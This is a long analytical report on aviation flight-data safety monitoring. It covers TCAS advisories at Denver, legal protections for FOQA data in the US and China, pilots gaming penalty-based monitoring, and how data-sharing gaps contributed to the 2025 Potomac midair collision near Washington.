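The analysts mapped 38,100 resolution advisories from 2006 to 2008, when their databases covered about 3 million flights. These events were common enough for a large airline to count by itself, but it lacked information about the other aircraft. Logan said Southwest had never been able to tell from its own recordings what the conflicts were. With the FAA's traffic data, it could see whether the other aircraft was an airliner or a private plane, and where conflicts kept occurring.

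The map of advisories showed clusters around closely spaced parallel runways and places where airliners mixed with private aircraft and helicopters, the kind of mix involved in the 2025 collision at Washington. Basehore said crews had responded appropriately in the vast majority of cases. The map could not explain every encounter, so the National Transportation Safety Board investigated some separately, and early signs suggested that this helped reduce risks quickly (Rosenkrans, *Declaration of Independence*, 2011).

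Pardee expected these advisories to be harder to reduce than the terrain warnings. Many of them came from a conflict between two sets of safety rules. For example, TCAS could issue an advisory for two aircraft 500 feet apart vertically, even though air traffic rules allowed that separation between instrument and visual traffic. CAST (2010) proposed studying how to change TCAS for these cases. Making TCAS less sensitive could remove unnecessary advisories, but it might also reduce protection against real collision risks.

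One of the three measures CAST adopted in 2010 aimed to redesign airspace and procedures where instrument and visual traffic met. CAST's *Modifying Airspace Design and Air Traffic Control (ATC) Procedures* (2019) records that the team closed the last part of that work in 2019 but does not report whether the advisory rate changed.

The ASIAS board later ordered another study of resolution advisories, with an emphasis on private and business aviation. The General Aviation Joint Steering Committee (2022) published a version based on data from May 2015 to April 2018, so the public received the results almost four years after the last flight in the study. The board and safety teams can see findings earlier, but a delay this long makes a public report a poor warning of a fast-growing problem.

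### Thirteen years at Denver

The problem of TCAS resolution advisories on one group of parallel approaches at Denver took especially long to fix. Aircraft landing on runways 16L and 16R had received many of these advisories since the airport completed a runway project in 2004. TCAS's alerting rules did not suit these closely spaced approaches, and the airport's high elevation made the system more sensitive.

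CAST's *TCAS Sensitivity Level Command* (2023) shows how long the search for a remedy took. In 2010 CAST decided to look for ways to reduce unnecessary advisories at high-altitude airports, and by the end of 2011 it had concluded that Denver was the only relevant one. It considered using ground equipment to make TCAS less sensitive, but dropped the idea in 2014 for lack of resources. CAST then moved its deadline for changing the approaches from the end of 2017 to the end of 2024, in seven postponements.

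In June 2019 controllers began keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically as they converged on the two approaches. This reduced advisories during that stage. But FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Alerts at Denver* (2022) reports that the overall rate remained about the same, because aircraft then received more advisories on the final approach. Analysts who counted only the advisories the change was designed to prevent would have thought it a success.

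Some crews worked around the warnings by selecting a TCAS mode that alerts them to nearby traffic but gives no instruction to climb or descend. They did this while the aircraft were still converging in about 17 per cent of operations, and about 20 per cent of aircraft switched to that mode after an advisory. The FAA worried that crews were becoming desensitised and might leave the protection off if they abandoned a landing. The unnecessary warnings had encouraged the kind of practical drift that monitoring is supposed to catch.

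On 30 November 2023, the FAA introduced approaches to runway 16R angled three degrees away from the usual path, after an assessment that ASIAS analysts supported. FAA's *Planned Implementation of 3° Lateral Offset Approaches Serving Runway 16R* says studies found that the new path would prevent advisories without requiring crews to turn off the instructions.

Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, counted 466 advisories near Denver in the 60 days before the change and 18 in the 60 days after. Aireon's *Tracking Mitigation Efficacy* says the count later averaged about 20 every 60 days. The company sells the monitoring service it used, and its comparison does not adjust for changes in traffic or weather. But such changes are unlikely to explain a lasting 96 per cent fall. The change worked, but it came almost 13 years after CAST took up the problem.

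### What can an airline learn from the average?

An airline can tell from its own data that its exceedance rate has fallen, but not whether the new rate is good. Don Carter, who managed flight safety programmes at Southwest, said the airline had seen encouraging improvements but had been forced to guess how much further it could go. Benchmarks let it compare itself with other airlines and could help it decide which problems to tackle next.

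Southwest at first had difficulty matching its measurements with those of ASIAS. Comparisons can also mislead because airlines fly different aircraft to different places. Suppose terrain warnings occur on 20 of every 100,000 arrivals at mountain airports and 2 of every 100,000 elsewhere. An airline that sends 30 per cent of its flights to mountain airports will have 7.4 warnings per 100,000 arrivals. One that sends 5 per cent there will have 2.9, even if its crews fly the same way. Comparing the airlines at the same airports would remove this difference.

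Data quality is another problem. An airline with a new programme may not recognise all its false terrain warnings, and those it misses are counted in the average that other airlines use. ASAP reports are even harder to compare because their number depends on how willing people are to write them. Carter and Logan thought airlines would get better at judging the data with time. Logan said Southwest's staff spent most of their time checking whether an apparent problem was real.

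Benchmarks also cannot reveal drift that all airlines share. If crews at every airline land from 97 per cent of their unstable approaches, an airline with the same figure will look normal. If all airlines improve at the same pace, one that has become much safer will still look average.

### Programmes outside the United States

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency coordinates a similar programme called Data4Safety. The airline association IATA runs Flight Data eXchange, which combines de-identified flight data from airlines in many countries and provides benchmarks. Unlike a purely national pool, an international one can compare airports and airlines across borders.

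The programs differ mainly in who can act on the results. The FAA both regulates airlines and runs US air traffic control, so it could change the altitudes that the Oakland study called into question. IATA can tell its members about a similar problem, but must persuade the authorities responsible for the airspace to fix it. In Europe, a fix may also depend on a national air traffic control provider. In 2020 the FAA said that ASIAS was working with Data4Safety and sharing its methods with US agencies responsible for road and pipeline safety.

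ASIAS has also shared its definitions and combined results with regional safety groups in the Americas and Asia-Pacific. The ICAO presentation of 2016 data to the Americas group ranked airports by their safety events. Airports such as St Thomas and Montego Bay came near the top mainly because of terrain alerts just after take-off. Most of these alerts occurred while the aircraft was still over the runway, and the analysts thought they posed little risk and might be bad data.

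## Why do pilots and airlines hand over their data?

A recording that reveals a hazard can also serve as evidence. If it shows that a crew landed after approaching much too fast, a chief pilot could use it to discipline them, a regulator to fine the airline, and an injured passenger's lawyer to argue that managers knew of the danger. According to AVweb's *FOQA*, the main legal fears behind resistance to American programmes are FAA enforcement, civil lawsuits, and public requests for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act.

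Pilots can't stop a recorder from recording, but they can keep quiet about why they flew as they did and about events the software missed. American airlines can withhold more, because they don't have to run a monitoring programme at all. When flight data monitoring became an international standard in 2005, the standard therefore covered only "nonpunitive" monitoring, as Flight Safety Digest put it. Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau (2008) repeats that requirement in *Guidelines for Implementing Flight Data Analysis Programmes* and expects both the government and airlines to respect it.

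### How the American protections work

At a unionised American airline, protection for pilots starts with an agreement between management and the pilots' union on who may see the data and how they may use it. Under FAA guidance, the union typically has a seat on the committee that sets the programme's policy. Pilots' representatives also sit on the team that reviews events and recommends corrections.

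The software hides the crew's identity early in the processing, but the gatekeeper can securely recover it for a limited period. If analysts need to ask a crew why it descended so fast, the gatekeeper must approve the contact and normally makes it personally. The analysts can then learn that a controller had kept the aircraft high, for example, without learning who was flying.

Under the FAA's definition, de-identification removes names as well as anything that would link the data to a particular flight or date. If an airline flies to a small airport once a day, a report of a hard landing there on 4 March identifies the crew to anyone with the roster. Giving only the month leaves about 30 possible flights, but adding the aircraft type might narrow them to two or three.

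The next protection limits what the FAA itself may do with the data. Airlines and pilots' associations had warned that they would stop taking part unless the agency put such a limit into its regulations. In April 2000, Congress told the FAA to propose one. The agency's first draft ruled out "punitive" enforcement but let it use the data for "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected, arguing that this exception "utterly destroys" the spirit of a programme, and the FAA dropped the exception.

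Under section 13.401 of the federal aviation regulations, which the FAA explained in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency may not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an FAA-approved plan, submit aggregate data and report each correction it makes.

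The FAA can withdraw its approval if an airline fails to correct a problem that its data show, or if it continues a pattern of violations after a warning. The airline then loses protection for any data it collects afterwards. The FAA also kept the right to act on evidence from other sources. If the aggregate data show many fast descents at one airport, the FAA can send inspectors there and act on violations they see.

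The exception for deliberate acts could be broad, because Section 13.401 does not define "deliberate". Most crews on an unstable approach land anyway, and those who do so knowingly break their airline's rule on purpose. But the FAA would struggle to build a case against them from programme data, because airlines only have to give it aggregates.

Another set of rules, Part 193, restricts what the FAA may pass on to others. Before the agency applied these rules to flight data in 2003, participating airlines kept even their aggregate data on their premises. The FAA's current order, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), covers recordings, statistics, airlines' own reports and the specific corrections they make. The FAA may still publish de-identified summaries to explain a new rule or to warn people who need to act on a hazard.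 It may also release data to support enforcement against criminal or deliberate acts.

During consultation on the order, one commenter wanted protection for any other data that airlines mixed in with their flight data. The FAA refused, because an airline could then keep almost anything secret by including it in a submission.

In 2012 Congress barred the FAA from publicly disclosing voluntarily submitted flight data and the ASIAS studies based on them (49 U.S.C. § 44735). In 2024 it extended the bar to other federal agencies that receive the data from the FAA. The bar does not apply to de-identified information or limit the NTSB's power to investigate accidents. Because MITRE holds the ASIAS data, the public can't obtain them by requesting FAA records.

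These protections leave two gaps. Section 13.401 restricts only the FAA, so a pilot's protection from an employer depends on the airline's policy and its agreement with the union. Section 44735 restricts federal agencies and leaves open whether a court can order an airline to give its recordings to an injured passenger's lawyer. ASIAS members agree not to use shared data in litigation, but that agreement does not bind the passenger.

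The people who run ASIAS say the terms have been kept. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes an FAA analyst who said some members had left after mergers, but none because of misused data. A business aviation representative said there had never been a breach. Both were recruiting new members at the time, and they might not have known about every leak. But pilots still seem to accept the terms. In 2026 the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, supported the programme in the only public comment on the FAA's paperwork filing.

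### Penalties in China

China required airlines to fit quick access recorders in 1997, much earlier than most countries required monitoring, but let each airline decide how to use the data. One aim was to speed up incident investigations. Another, according to Aviation Week's *Sichuan Airlines To Introduce Tough Safety Measures*, was to make pilots more conscious of their performance.

Many airlines used the recordings to punish pilots. *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) describes how managers at Shanghai Airlines, which began monitoring in 2000, punished crews for exceedances and named them in notices to the whole fleet. Fan Hai-xiang, who directed the airline's flight training centre, said that crews explained as little as possible to avoid making trouble for themselves or their colleagues. What they did say often took two or three weeks to reach the safety staff.

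Captains also let first officers fly less, because the airline punished the captain as well for a first officer's mistake. That incentive could be strong, judging by the UK CAA's example of 6,000 landings. If the captains' and first officers' landings each follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads in that example, about 40 per cent of the first officers' landings would exceed 1.8 g, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the captains'. A captain who took every landing would avoid most of the penalties, but the first officers would get less practice before becoming captains.

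The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) recognised the problem and in 2003 asked airlines to create non-punitive programmes. Shanghai Airlines tried a "conditional" version in 2005 and adopted it fully in 2006. A crew could avoid discipline for a minor or moderate exceedance only if they reported it within 48 hours, the recording confirmed their report, and they had no related exceedance in the previous 12 months. The table shows how the airline applied this to hard landings.

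| Load at touchdown | Typical Chinese programme | Shanghai Airlines' conditional programme |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.4 g | Counselling | Trend monitoring only, if the crew meets the conditions |
| 1.6 g | Possible fine, suspension and naming to the fleet | Counselling, with no names given to managers if the crew reports in time |
| 1.8 g | Same | Discipline, but no naming if the crew reports in time and the event does not recur |
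| 2.0 g | Same | Suspension, retraining, naming and a possible fine, even if the crew reports it |

Some middle managers disliked losing control over discipline. One, who was responsible for two Boeing 737 fleets, asked Fan which crew was behind an exceedance. He said that if the crew belonged to another manager's fleet, he would do nothing in his own. Fan wanted him to check his own crews for the same problem, and withholding the names gave the manager a reason to.

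Crews filed 4 reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. From the 1,518 reports filed under the new policy from 2005 to 2007, the airline issued 77 notices to the fleet and named crews in nine of them. Fan said that the exceedance rate had not risen and that captains were comfortable letting first officers fly again.

The increase is large, but it doesn't show that pilots had become more open in general. A pilot who suspected a hard landing now had good reason to report it just in case, since reporting could prevent a penalty for staying silent, and many reports concerned events that pilots only suspected. The figures also come from the airline itself, and Rosenkrans gives none from an airline that kept the old policy. They are better evidence that penalties had suppressed reporting than that removing some penalties made flying safer.

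### What has the Chinese regulator changed?

In 2009 a CAAC official acknowledged that some airlines still used flight data mainly to punish pilots, and said the regulator would soon issue a document limiting flight data programmes to improving safety. But the CAAC later put more emphasis on personal discipline. CAAC's *Strengthen Behavior and Discipline Construction of Aviation Safety Staff* (2021) describes a regional trial that scores flight crews on their operations, training and daily behaviour, and includes a list of misconduct. The trial also includes "operational quality tracking", but the paper does not specify whether recorder data affect the scores.

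The CAAC presented this as part of a "positive and just safety culture", but it also listed "no-punishment" among the typical problems it wanted to correct. It reported that in north-east China, where assessments also covered mechanics, controllers and other staff, events involving human factors fell by 55 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the same quarter of 2020. The CAAC's figures can't show how much of that fall came from staff making fewer mistakes, staff reporting fewer of them, or the pandemic's effect on how much airlines flew.

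China's newest rule, the Ministry of Transport's *Civil Aviation Safety Management Regulations* (2025), took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires large airlines to have a safety policy that encourages reporting and states which behaviour is unacceptable and when discipline does not apply. The CAAC must also set principles for protecting safety data and their sources. The regulation does not mention flight data monitoring or itself grant pilots immunity, so a pilot's protection will depend on each airline's policy and the principles the CAAC adopts.

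The Ministry of Transport's *Definitions*, which covers airline operations, describes flight data monitoring as a way to find hazards, follow trends, improve training and check whether corrections work. It does not list discipline as a use, although that omission does not forbid it.

Some Chinese researchers are working on ways to score individual pilots. Wang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Refined evaluation model for pilot's individual exceedance risk based on QAR data*, propose a method based on recorded exceedances. *Pilot safety performance evaluation based on Quick Access Recorder* offers another, partly to help airlines choose training for pilots who need it. An airline could use the same score to set pay, so its effect on pilots would depend on who sees it and what happens after a bad one.

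Accuracy matters more when a score affects someone's income. Liu (2023), in *Aviation Safety Risk Analysis and Flight Technology Assessment Issues*, notes that weather or the aircraft causes many exceedances, and that monitoring in China pays too little attention to causes. In a modelling exercise, Liu also trained a neural network to assess pilots' skill, and it was 85.7 per cent accurate. At that rate, about one assessment in seven would be wrong. An unnecessary simulator session is a minor inconvenience, but few pilots would accept losing pay on the basis of such assessments.

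### Do pilots fly to avoid the trigger?

Penalties can also change how pilots fly in ways that may not reduce risk. The best-documented worry is about hard landings. Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. A longer flare can soften the landing, but at 140 knots the aircraft travels about 700 feet along the runway every three seconds, which leaves less room to stop.

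Boeing and a regional safety group raised this problem in ICAO's *Focused Discussion* (2024). A hard landing is one in which the loads may have exceeded what the aircraft's structure was designed for, usually because it was descending at more than 10 feet per second. Some airlines penalise pilots for landings that are merely firm, judging them by the g reading at touchdown. Boeing examined 570,000 flights by recent 737s and found that 99.97 per cent of landings were below the level at which the maintenance manual calls for an inspection. Only about 170 landings reached that level, which is itself cautious.

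According to the paper, penalties lead to longer landings and a higher risk of running off the runway. It advises airlines not to use the g reading as a safety indicator or in pilots' scores. But Boeing's figures, as the paper reports them, cover structural loads. They show that dangerous loads are rare, but do not show that pilots who feared a penalty landed further along the runway than pilots who did not.

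Other evidence comes from people who have seen punitive programmes at work. At the 2008 seminar that Rosenkrans covered, Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain in China, said that fear of the "QAR police" impaired pilots' judgement. In *FOQA erroneous detections*, a pilot writing as Dan Winterland (2017) claimed that some Chinese airlines docked pay for exceedances. Winterland wrote that pilots knew which measurements counted and flew to meet them, and knew what they could get away with because no one measured it. This is an anonymous forum post, so it is weak evidence on its own.

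Fan's account of captains who stopped letting first officers fly is stronger, because he worked with the crews and described a specific change that reversed when the policy did. It shows pilots making flights somewhat less safe to avoid penalties, though they changed who flew rather than how they flew. Given this account and the testimony about landings, pilots probably do game the monitoring where penalties are severe, but no one has established how common this is or whether it has caused accidents.

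Airlines could measure gaming with data they already have. Pilots can hold a descent rate just below a limit, so if an airline penalizes rates above 1,000 feet per minute, gaming might appear as an unusual number of approaches between 950 and 1,000. Pilots can't control the force of a landing as precisely, so analysts would look for softer landings further along the runway after a penalty for hard landings came in. They would compare these with landings at an airline that had no such penalty.

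If crews gamed the measure, it would also become misleading. Suppose an airline starts fining crews for hard landings. The share of landings above 1.8 g falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent, but the share that touch down too far along the runway rises from 2 to 4 per cent. A manager who tracked only hard landings would conclude that the fines had halved the problem.

### What confidentiality costs

Analysts lose context when they remove identifying details. Without the date, they can't look up the weather, and without names they can't tell whether a few crews cause most of the events, as with the missed control checks in business aviation. An airline can replace each name with a random code, so that analysts can see repeated events without knowing who was involved. But the more details it attaches to a code, the easier it is to work out the name.

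Confidentiality can also slow the follow-up. If an airline processes its recordings once a month, a crew may have made dozens of landings before anyone asks about a particular one. If the gatekeeper's access to their names has expired by then, or the gatekeeper refuses permission, nobody can ask. Prompt reports from crews avoid much of this delay, which is another reason to protect the people who write them.

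Outsiders can't check the results, and this is the hardest drawback to reduce. The FAA does not publish what it receives from airlines' programmes, and only ASIAS members can see the results on its web portal. Members may not discuss shared information on social media. Passengers therefore can't find out whether an airline's rate of unstable approaches is rising, and independent researchers can't test claims that a correction worked.

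In its order on disclosure, the FAA argued that the public doesn't need the data because the agency can check that airlines have corrected a problem and that the correction is still working. This argument is reasonable when the problem lies with an airline, but less convincing when the FAA may be at fault, as with the minimum altitudes near Oakland, because the agency then decides how much of its own mistakes to reveal to the public.

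### Would contributions stop if more became public?

Supporters of secrecy have some evidence that airlines and pilots would withhold data without it. Airlines kept their aggregate data on their own premises until the FAA granted legal protection. Airlines and pilots' associations also threatened to withdraw in 2000, though they were negotiating and had reason to exaggerate. Twelve American airlines had programmes in 2001, and 57 operators had them in 2026. Legal protection probably contributed to that growth, but recorders and software also improved over those 25 years.

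The threat to leave is credible partly because monitoring is voluntary in the United States. Congress could require airlines to record flight data, as many other countries have, but crews could still choose not to explain what the data showed. China required recorders and received little explanation from crews.

Some kinds of publication carry more risk than others. Releasing recordings of individual flights could expose crews. A public ranking of airlines would not expose crews, but it would give managers a reason to define exceedances narrowly or look for fewer of them, and the most careful airline might look the worst. Publishing national or airport-wide rates would be much less risky for airlines, as long as several of them shared the traffic. If one airline flew 90 per cent of the arrivals at an airport, the airport's rate would be close to its own.

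The law already allows some disclosure, because section 44735 does not protect de-identified information and the FAA may publish summaries of systemic problems. ASIAS members would still have to agree to release data that MITRE holds. A public database of close encounters between aircraft was also proposed after the 2025 collision near Washington.

Independent auditors could inspect the identified data, which can't safely become public, under a duty of confidentiality. They could then publish whether an airline or the FAA had corrected the problems it found. Pilots would have to trust the auditors as they now trust their gatekeepers, and some might not.

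The claim that contributions would stop is strongest for data that identify crews or airlines and much weaker for airport-wide rates. The FAA could test it by publishing rates for a few busy airports and watching whether airlines sent less data or crews filed fewer reports. When the FAA first protected flight data in 2003, it expected to win airlines' trust one step at a time, and it could widen public access the same way.

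## Why did the data not prevent the 2025 collision at Washington?

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter died. The FAA already had years of radar tracks showing airliners and helicopters passing close to each other there. The airport's controllers had also asked for the helicopter chart to carry a warning at the spot where the two aircraft later collided.

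### How the aircraft came together

The jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita, was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. The change took the jet over the east bank of the river. The helicopter was flying south along the same bank on Route 4, a charted helicopter route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height above the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path to runway 33, and the gap would be smaller farther out over the water.

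The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low. Several errors, each within tolerance, had added up, so the crew believed they were below the altitude limit.

The controller was relying on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he had the jet in sight, but he was probably looking at the wrong lights. The helicopter crew missed the word "circling" in one message because of poor reception, and they missed the instruction to pass behind the jet because someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a microphone switch as it was transmitted. The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS, announced "traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. It did not tell the jet's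 crew to climb or descend, because TCAS suppresses those instructions, called resolution advisories, below 900 feet during descent.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to an approach path, had not regularly reviewed its routes and data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the tower team's high workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. It listed the lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

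### What each source held

The table covers encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport. Some of the evidence came from measured positions and some from reports people wrote.

| Source | Period | Number | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIAS radar analysis: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| ASIAS radar analysis: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
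| FAA radar analysis of helicopter Routes 1 and 4: within 1,000 feet | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 4,067 | 47 |
| FAA radar analysis of helicopter Routes 1 and 4: within 500 feet | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 | 4.0 |
| Airline recorders: TCAS "traffic" alerts | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | 111 |
| Airline recorders: resolution advisories | 2021–2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Pilots' ASAP reports of close calls | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
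| Controllers' mandatory reports of close calls | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |

The count of very close encounters on radar and the count of reports that pilots chose to write over a longer period are both 85 by coincidence. ASIAS found its encounters among 944,179 take-offs and landings. The 15,214 wider encounters were 1.6 per cent of these, and the 85 very close ones were about 0.009 per cent, or one in 11,000. The NTSB gives 0.004 per cent for the very close encounters, which does not match its own counts.

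The NTSB's monthly averages for the FAA's radar analysis are also doubtful. It reports 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet and 5.6 within 500 feet, which match the totals divided by 62 months. But the period from January 2018 to February 2025 is 86 months, and dividing by 86 gives the lower averages in the table. Two missing years of data would explain the difference, though the NTSB mentions no such gap beside the figures. The totals are safer to use than either set of averages.

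The investigation also reported about 15 resolution advisories a month, but that figure covers conflicts with every kind of aircraft. Ground receivers picked up 366 advisories within ten nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in 123 cases. In 56 of those it was a helicopter, nearly always flown by a police or medical operator. The airlines' recordings, which isolate conflicts with helicopters, contain only 1.6 advisories a month.

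Even that lower figure leaves out the most dangerous part of the approach, where aircraft are too low for TCAS to give resolution advisories. TCAS still gives "traffic" alerts there, but about half the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record them.

The FAA's radar also showed how high the helicopters flew. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 523 helicopter flights used the northern section of Route 4, where the collision happened. About half of them, 260, exceeded the published altitude limit at least once. The FAA had never used its radar data to count these exceedances.

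The written reports described similar dangers. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported to NASA's confidential reporting system that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the aircraft on approach, with no warning from the controllers. The pilot asked for better separation between arriving aircraft and helicopters. Another pilot, who had changed course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter, thought confusion about where aircraft should be during approaches to runway 33 might have been to blame.

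These reports were easy to overlook. The 85 ASAP reports about helicopters were among 16,116 connected with the airport, and the 90 mandatory reports were among 172,518. An analyst who searched for close calls with helicopters would have found them, but one who read a random sample of a hundred ASAP reports would probably have found none.

### Where the warning was lost

The FAA had software, called Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA), designed to find risky encounters automatically. It scores encounters by how close two aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are converging, then sends the riskiest to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA produced 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport, and the reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision.

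The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet and could have collided, or in which a pilot reports a collision hazard. Radar had recorded 348 encounters within 500 feet on the two helicopter routes since 2018, and some of these probably fell in the period the reviewers covered. But the reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation sets no minimum distance, so a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without breaking one. The reviewers also did not normally look for voluntary reports from the pilots and controllers involved, some of whom had described the danger.

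In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for examining groups of encounters to find shared causes, but stopped it after three months to revise it. By January 2026 the agency was using the process in a few areas and had no date for introducing it nationally.

ASIAS could obtain the ARIA data and the resolution advisories picked up by ground receivers, but it did not actively monitor either. Its analysts did use the airlines' recordings, and had noticed some collision risk near bridges north and south of the airport. They could not see the same risk closer to the runways, where TCAS gives no resolution advisories. National comparisons also combined all of an airport's traffic, so they could not show a problem specific to helicopters.

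PSA Airlines had a FOQA programme, sent its data to ASIAS and checked the pooled results every month. Those results appeared three to six months after the airline submitted its data. A near collision in the same area had already drawn attention to the hazard in 2013, so the delay probably mattered less than what the results left out. PSA had no access to the FAA's radar-based counts. It required pilots to report resolution advisories but not "traffic" alerts, so they did not have to report a conflict at an altitude too low for a resolution advisory. Two of the four PSA pilots interviewed by investigators didn't know the helicopter routes existed.

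The Army had even less information. Defense Department policy required it to monitor flight data, but an Army official testified that the department had declined requests to fund the work. The Army used recorded data from its Black Hawks only for maintenance. It did not belong to ASIAS, and it did not routinely hear when one of its helicopters had triggered a resolution advisory in an airliner.

Army pilots also rarely filed reports. A search of the Army's database covering October 2019 to February 2025 found no reports of near misses around the airport. The safety officer of one company in the battalion had filed one near-miss report in about nine months in the post, about a bird strike, and told investigators he had "a pretty easy job". Two months before the collision, an inspection had rated the battalion's safety management 94 per cent compliant.

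Unlike the pilots at Shanghai Airlines, these crews said they felt comfortable raising concerns, so fear of punishment does not seem to explain their silence. Many believed the 200-foot limit kept them safely below arriving jets, and a pilot who thinks two aircraft have passed at a safe distance has no reason to report a near miss.

The NTSB thought flight data monitoring would probably have revealed the excess altitudes, but that depends on which measurements analysts used. If they had relied on the pressure readings that misled the crews, many flights above the limit might have appeared to be below it. They would have needed to compare those readings with heights from radio altimeters, which do not depend on air pressure. Airlines cross-check their sensors in a similar way.

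### The controllers who asked for changes

Some controllers had recognised the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a helicopter working group. It proposed moving Route 4 east, over Interstate 295 and away from the approach to runway 33. Members remembered raising the idea again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations", and another knew of no formal reply. The NTSB could not obtain any documents recording the requests or responses, so the account of them relies on people's memories.

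A later proposal, from 2022, is better documented. The group used ARIA's reports to choose three "hotspots" where it wanted the helicopter chart to warn pilots of a higher collision risk. One was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office made other changes the group requested but left out the hotspots, because its specifications reserved that term for places on the ground.

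The automatic reports had therefore helped controllers find where a collision would later happen, even though the official review found no near collisions in them. More data or a better detector would not have removed the obstacle the controllers then faced. The FAA could have used a different word for the warning, or moved the route. Its own rules also required an annual review of each helicopter chart, but it could not produce a record of one for Washington.

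### How "make it work" became normal

The tower and the approach control facility had agreed that, on request, arriving aircraft would be spaced at least four miles apart to leave room for departures. An FAA review begun the day after the collision found that only 60 per cent of them still had that spacing when they reached the runway. Controllers created extra room by asking some crews to switch to runway 33, as they did on the night of the collision. They kept helicopters moving by asking helicopter pilots to maintain visual separation. A former manager estimated that the tower left it to pilots to keep helicopters and airliners apart "99% of the time".

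The tower's operations manager at the time of the accident testified that controllers would "just make it work", and that this had become normal. In 2023 the approach facility asked for a lower hourly limit on arrivals, but district management reportedly called the request "too political". Each workaround prevented delays, and people had little reason to question it while it kept working.

Helicopter crews had adapted too. An Army instructor admitted that, to avoid a possible wait, he sometimes requested visual separation before he had seen the other aircraft, if he knew it was far enough away. The controller would then wrongly assume that the pilot had already found the right aircraft. The NTSB concluded that heavy reliance on visual separation had led to "a drift in operating practices", and cited Rasmussen's work on how such drift develops.

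One part of this drift would have been simple to measure. The tower's written procedures said that a separate controller should normally handle helicopters from 10 am to 9.30 pm on weekdays. On the day of the accident, a separate controller did so for only about an hour and 20 minutes. That evening, one controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although enough staff were present to split the work. Homendy, the board's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the controller recalled feeling "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. About 90 seconds before it, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies.

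A manager could have tracked the share of scheduled hours in which the positions were combined. But in 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the positions, and in 2024 it stopped requiring them to log why. Those changes removed a direct measure of how far daily practice had moved from the written procedure.

### Did false alarms matter?

The controller's radar display sounded a conflict alert about 26 seconds before the collision. Such alerts were common in the tower. Investigators heard one in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour, though some of those transmissions caught the same continuing alert. The display used the same warning for every conflict, whether the aircraft were about to collide or would soon move apart.

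In a study of 607 alerts cited by the NTSB, Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007) found that controllers did not respond to 44 per cent of those near airports. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert sounded. An estimated 81 to 87 per cent of alerts were nuisance alerts, so only about one in six gave a controller useful information.

Little evidence suggests that the controller ignored the final alert. He had been busy with another helicopter, and contacted the one involved about six seconds after the alert began. But he asked whether the crew could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it, instead of warning both crews and telling them which way to turn. His trust in visual separation probably affected that choice more than the earlier alerts did. A distinctive alarm for the most urgent conflicts might still have helped him recognise the danger.

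False alarms more clearly influenced the design of TCAS. Its designers turned off resolution advisories at low heights partly because the technology of the time would have produced too many unnecessary ones. The NTSB reports simulations of the accident using a newer system, ACAS Xa, which also suppresses advisories at those heights. When researchers changed it to allow them down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent. The board asked the FAA to study whether a lower cut-off would be safe, since a change that prevents this accident could cause unnecessary climbs on other approaches.

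### Would Washington have stood out beforehand?

Warnings in the data are easy to find after an accident has shown where to look, so the fairest test is whether an analyst comparing airports in 2024 would have picked Washington. Using the measure that ASIAS was already using, the analyst probably would not have. From February 2020 to February 2025, aircraft near the airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. Washington ranked 114th of 257 airports.

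The 15,214 encounters alone cannot show that Washington was unusually dangerous, because the NTSB gives no matching count for other airports. ASIAS produced the figure after the collision, and the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. The count used a limit of one nautical mile, which includes many cases in which a helicopter was waiting safely for a jet to pass.

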